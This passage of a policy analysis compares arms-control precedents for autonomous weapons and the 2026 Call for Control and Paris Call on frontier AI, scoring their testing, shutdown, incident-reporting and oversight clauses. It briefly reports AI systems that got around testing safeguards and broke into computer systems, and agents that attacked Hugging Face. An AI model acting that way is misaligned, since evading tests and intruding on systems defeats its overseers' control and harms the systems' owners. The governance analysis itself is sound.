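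Stop Killer Robots suspects that opponents agree to long mandates to keep the subject out of the Assembly. It said in 2024 that some states had kept the Assembly from mandating negotiations that year, which confined formal work to the convention (Stop Killer Robots (2024)). This is Floridi's displacement argument applied to a forum. The suspicion is plausible because opponents can easily say "let the experts finish first" while a mandate is running. Proving it would take evidence from governments that wanted Assembly negotiations and held back because of the mandate.

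### How the landmine and cluster-munition treaties began

States that wanted a stricter treaty have twice negotiated one outside this convention. In May 1996, the convention's parties restricted antipersonnel mines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a ban. They negotiated under rules that allowed a vote, and they refused the exceptions the United States asked for. In December 1997, 122 of them signed the treaty.

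Ten years later, Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the convention's parties for a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The title of their UN paper, *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006), would nearly fit the 2026 proposal, and four of the six states were also among the seven that made the 2026 proposal. The parties agreed only to more expert discussions. Norway immediately announced separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

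In both cases the convention had produced a weak result, and willing states still negotiated a stronger treaty outside it. So accepting a weak mandate prevents a stronger treaty only if supporters treat the mandate as a reason to wait. After the 2021 conference, Human Rights Watch called for a separate process, and UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, saw the same conditions that had led to the earlier treaties. But no government started a separate process the way Canada and Norway had. Perhaps governments took the mandate as a reason to wait, or did not want a treaty without the major military powers.

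In the cluster-munition talks, supporters of the strong text also rejected a weak one. In 2011 the United States backed a new protocol to the older convention that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. The United States said the protocol would have required it to stop using more than two million of its own. About 50 states objected that the protocol would make weapons they had already banned look acceptable, and it failed.

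That was a real loss, because the protocol might have bound countries that were never going to join the Dublin treaty. The objectors judged that protecting the complete ban mattered more. They were in a position to refuse because they already had their treaty, whereas supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have no existing treaty to rely on.

### Whether those treaties influenced non-members

The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty. If the treaties still changed how those countries behaved, a treaty on autonomous weapons that they don't join could be worth having. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the landmine treaty did influence outsiders. American policy gives his argument some support, because an order President Obama issued in 2014 is hard to explain without the treaty. He told the armed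 forces to follow its main rules everywhere except the Korean peninsula, with the stated aim of eventually joining.

But President Trump cancelled the policy in 2020. President Biden restored it in 2022, and two years later his administration agreed to send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. Congress had also suspended exports of these mines in 1992, too early for the treaty to have been the cause.

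The cluster-munition treaty may have influenced manufacturers. In 2016 Textron, the last American company making these weapons, announced that it would stop, saying the political environment made it hard to get foreign sales approved. The treaty had made the weapons more controversial and led some investors to avoid their makers. But the announcement came soon after the US government suspended deliveries to Saudi Arabia because of civilian deaths in Yemen, so the treaty was at most part of the cause.

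The war in Ukraine is much less encouraging. Russia has used landmines and cluster munitions extensively, and Ukraine has also used cluster munitions, which the United States began supplying in 2023. The threat from Russia, which never joined the landmine treaty, also led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland to give notice in 2025 that they would leave it. The evidence suggests that these treaties can restrain outsiders in peacetime, when a weapon is not very useful to them, but do little once a government thinks its survival is at stake.

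A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably influence non-members less than the landmine treaty did. Much of the pressure on landmine users came from photographs of mines and of the people they had injured. Autonomy can be a software setting, so the same drone may attack with or without a pilot's approval. A news report notes that public information does not always establish how much humans were involved in an attack, so critics would often be unable to prove that a non-member had used a banned weapon. Armies also have more to gain from autonomy than they had from mines, because a drone that needs no radio link is harder to jam.

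It would also be harder to get states to join. Finland was one of the 44 states behind the 2025 working paper, and that same year it gave notice that it was leaving the landmine treaty. It might well accept a protocol that also bound Russia but refuse one that bound only itself and friendly states. Ukraine has even more reason to make that distinction.

A narrower treaty would be easier for such states to accept. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A country that relies on automatic systems to shoot down missiles could join such a treaty and keep those systems. The willing states could start drafting it now and still attend the talks in Geneva, as many governments did with cluster munitions after 2007. If the consensus talks then produced a binding protocol, the willing states would have lost little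 besides the time their diplomats spent on the separate treaty.

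## The Paris Call of November 2026

Governments can also act on frontier AI without the major powers. Two groups of them did so in the autumn of 2026, though neither wrote a treaty. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, asking companies to test their models and UN members to consider an international body. On 9 November, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is too early to measure the effects of either text, so for now readers can judge them only by their wording and signatories.

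### Who signed each text

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control just before world leaders met at the UN. The signatories cited AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the first 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Two signatories are from Finland and one is from the Commission, so the list covers 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the number of countries as 21, perhaps because another had joined or because Finland was counted twice. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

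The Paris Call came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron held in Paris and by video. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada published a list of six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands published a list that also includes Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The Canadian list has ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also has four civil society organisations, including the AI safety groups LawZero and SaferAI. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI and all four organisations. The text stayed open to new signatures, so later lists may be longer.

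US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported on 10 November. Macron still claimed to have "secured commitments from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026).

Google and Meta may not have refused to sign. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), executives from only seven companies took part. But ten companies signed, so at least three signed without an executive at the meeting, and Google and Meta could presumably have done the same. Both had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they had no general objection to voluntary texts.

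Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both texts. The other fifteen countries behind the Call for Control, such as Germany and Singapore, probably did not sign the Paris text mainly because their leaders were not at Macron's meeting, rather than because they rejected it. Every government whose leader took part was on the list of signatories by the next day.

The Paris format had one clear advantage over the Call for Control, which no company signed. Under it, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made promises to foreign governments even though their own government stayed out. But the firmest duties fall on "developers of frontier models", a term the text doesn't define, and some of the ten companies could reasonably conclude that these duties don't apply to them. Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, and Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others have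 built.

### The clauses compared

The Call for Control mostly asks others to act, while the Paris signatories promise to act themselves. It is much easier to write "mandatory" into a request than into a promise, so some difference in firmness is to be expected. The table puts the main qualifiers in italics.

| Subject | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Companies adopt mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluation with *"sufficient access"* | Developers support independent evaluation *"where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"*, *"as appropriate"* and in line with *"existing practices and arrangements"* |
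| Shutdown | No specific clause | Developers install mechanisms to shut down model operations *"within their control"*, including during training and internal use |
| Incident reporting | Governments develop shared reporting of serious incidents | Signatories *"recognize the value"* of stronger reporting and of *"exploring whether"* a new mechanism would help |
| Oversight | UN members *"explore creating"* an international institution | Signatories ensure compliance with standards that national authorities have *"established or recognized"* |

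"Mandatory" in the Call for Control is weaker than it sounds. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the leaders had urged binding measures, but they asked for companies to include mandatory testing in their own safety protocols, not for any parliament to pass a law. Still, they wanted tests before deployment and enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. A developer that first gave evaluators access a month after launch could keep its Paris promise and still fall short of the September request.

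The Paris Call goes further on shutdown. It covers models in training and internal use, so it would have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In September the US Senate failed to pass a bill requiring an emergency off switch. Two of the leading American developers have now voluntarily promised something similar.

The promise may not change much, because a developer can already stop a model that runs on its own servers. The text also gives "restrictions" as an example of a shutdown mechanism, so the mechanism may not have to stop the model completely. The phrase "within their control" excludes a model that someone has stolen or downloaded. This limit is reasonable, because no company can switch off a copy running on someone else's computer, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous cases. The signatories acknowledge the related danger of "abliteration" (altering a model so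 that it no longer refuses harmful requests), but they promise nothing specific about it.

The incident clause is more detailed than its September counterpart but makes a weaker commitment. It mentions cyberattacks, failures of control over AI, and "precursor signals of serious harm", which could cover a near miss. The heading commits all signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the text under it doesn't specify who must report to whom, or how quickly. ABC Color reported that the signatories had committed themselves to stronger incident reporting, which fairly summarizes the heading but somewhat overstates what the clause requires.

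The Call for Control has the bolder idea on oversight, an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed it, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But the leaders ask UN members only to explore the idea, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they did not specify the thresholds.

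The Paris signatories leave oversight to national authorities. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

The firmest wording in the Paris Call is the signatories' promise of "strict compliance" with national safety standards. The promise adds little where a standard is already law, as in the EU, and nothing where no standard exists. It could matter if an authority formally recognised a voluntary standard. If Britain recognised a test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic would have promised to comply strictly with it, even without a new British law.

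The same clause calls for "independent third-party evaluation" without the qualifier "as appropriate". If a critic quotes this passage, a developer can answer with the heavily qualified one, and would probably have the better argument because the qualified passage deals specifically with what developers must do.

No known source shows that the Paris Call started as a draft of the Call for Control and was then weakened. France hosted the Paris talks and had not signed the September text. The two uses of "appropriate" in the evaluation clause may come from two separate objectors or just from hurried drafting, and an earlier draft would help to settle which. Five governments asked for mandatory testing in September and signed a text without it in November. They have not withdrawn the request, since the two texts are compatible.

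### Earlier texts in the Paris Call

In the preamble, the signatories credit five earlier efforts with having "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation":

- the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers
- the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- the meeting between leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026
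- the UN Security Council's meeting on AI on 23 September
- the Call for Control

None of these citations commits the signatories to anything new. Two refer to meetings, and the signatories don't promise to carry out any of the other three. Britain, France and Japan had not signed the Call for Control in September. By citing it here, they give it some credit without accepting its request for mandatory testing.

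The Paris text's biggest missed opportunity is the way it cites the Seoul commitments. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia never signed those commitments. If the Paris text had said "we undertake to carry out" the commitments, these five companies would have taken on the same duties, including the promise to stop. That wording would also have renewed the pressure on Mistral to publish its missing framework.

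The body of the text goes slightly further on the international network of government testing institutes, which has changed its name since 2024. The signatories commit to "reinforcing technical cooperation" and recognise that the network can help make test results comparable. This gives the network a direction for its work, but no money, task or date.

The word "existing" appears five times in the commitments, describing frameworks, networks, practices, incident-response arrangements and reporting arrangements. Building on these can save time, but it makes it harder to tell what a signatory has agreed to do differently.

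### Floridi's indicators, clause by clause

Floridi's four indicators are meant for texts like this one, which is finished but whose effects are unknown. They are a review or expiry date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for identifiable actors, and some monitoring or reporting.

| Clause of the Paris Call | Who has to act | Indicator it helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | None |
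| Publish non-sensitive findings and create a public repository | Everyone | Reporting |
| Ensure compliance with national safety standards | Everyone | Monitoring, where an authority already does it |
| Clarify legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Policy makers | Binding successor, but with no timetable |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Frontier developers | Duties and reporting |
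| Support independent evaluation | Frontier developers | Duties, weakly |
| Install shutdown mechanisms | Frontier developers | Duties |
| Work on a governance structure with independent oversight | Developers | Duties, weakly |
| Share information about incidents | Nobody in particular | None |
| Offer whistleblowers secure channels | Policy makers | Duties |

The Paris Call does not adequately provide for review, because it has no expiry date and its signatories did not agree to meet again. The Canadian government describes the statement as "being updated", but this seems to refer to the list of signatories.

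The Paris Call also fails to set up a binding successor, though it comes closer here. The signatories agree on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework", and policy makers recognise that the law must clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. A campaigner for a liability law could quote both passages. But neither gives a date, and Libnanews reports that the French presidency's communiqué had no timetable or penalties.

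The text does better on duties, because a reader can list the governments and companies and ask each of them about disclosure, shutdown mechanisms or whistleblower channels. The whistleblower clause is probably the best of these. Governments commit to channels through which employees can report systemic risks "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A government whose law lets an AI company sue or dismiss an employee for such a report would probably have to change that law to keep its promise, so this clause has a better chance than most of becoming law.

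The text only partly passes on reporting. Developers and governments would publish findings about models, but nobody has to report on whether the signatories are keeping their promises. A developer could fill the repository with test results without revealing whether it had built a shutdown mechanism. No one has the job of hosting the repository or deciding which findings are too sensitive for it.

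The Paris Call meets one indicator, partly meets another and misses two. This is close to the result for the Seoul commitments, but the similar scores make the Paris Call look better than it is, because the Seoul commitments had a deadline and the Paris text has no date that could have the same effect. Floridi also gives no verdict on a text that meets only one or two indicators, so the score leaves the question open. The missing features are still a fairly precise list of what a follow-up meeting would have to add.

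### Critics and the safety groups that signed

The French safety group CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc's report also noted that it sets no shared risk limits. Both points are correct, and the second probably matters more. A developer could find that its model helps novices make a biological weapon, disclose this, and release the model anyway without clearly breaking a Paris promise. The Seoul commitments at least require each company to set its own limit and stop if it cannot stay within it. The five companies that signed both had already promised more on this point in Seoul than they did in the Paris Call.

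The columnist Parmy Olson called the declaration from the February 2025 Paris summit vague. In *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, Olson asked for clearer capability thresholds and a deadline for binding international law, but the 2026 text has neither.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, had no complaint about the content. But he told Global News that without regulators to follow up, such a statement "will never work. Because it hasn't worked before" (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). That is too strong as a general rule, since the Seoul deadline got companies to publish frameworks without a regulator. It is more convincing as a prediction about this text, which lacks even a deadline.

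Canada also has a reason to go easy on at least one signatory. Shortly before the declaration, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a federal investment of $1.6 billion in Cohere, Global News reported. His government had also recently made another voluntary agreement with AI companies, on pollution and noise from data centres. The two agreements fit the pattern that Floridi describes, though they do not prove that Canada is using them to avoid legislation.

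The published lists of signatories don't include LawZero's or SaferAI's reasons for signing. Their earlier work suggests they did not think the text was enough. Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero, had wanted regulation alongside the Seoul commitments, and SaferAI had given the companies' frameworks low scores.

They may have signed to gain influence over what comes next. Researchers are among those committed to building the common evaluation framework, so a group that signs has a good claim to help write it. If SaferAI could get a measurable risk threshold into that framework, signing would have been well worthwhile. If the framework never appears, the companies can still cite Bengio's signature alongside their own.

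Britain has the clearest plan for follow-up. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement while Britain chairs the G20, according to Stanciuc. He joined Macron's meeting remotely, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute and planned to put AI at the forefront of the G20 presidency in 2027, Libnanews reported. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could bring in the two most important absentees. They could also insist on weaker wording, as may have happened with the G20's version of the OECD principles.

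There is little sign so far that the Paris Call has influenced its corporate signatories. When OpenAI named its outside assessors a week after signing, it cited the White House Accord, although the Paris evaluation clause covers the same kind of work.
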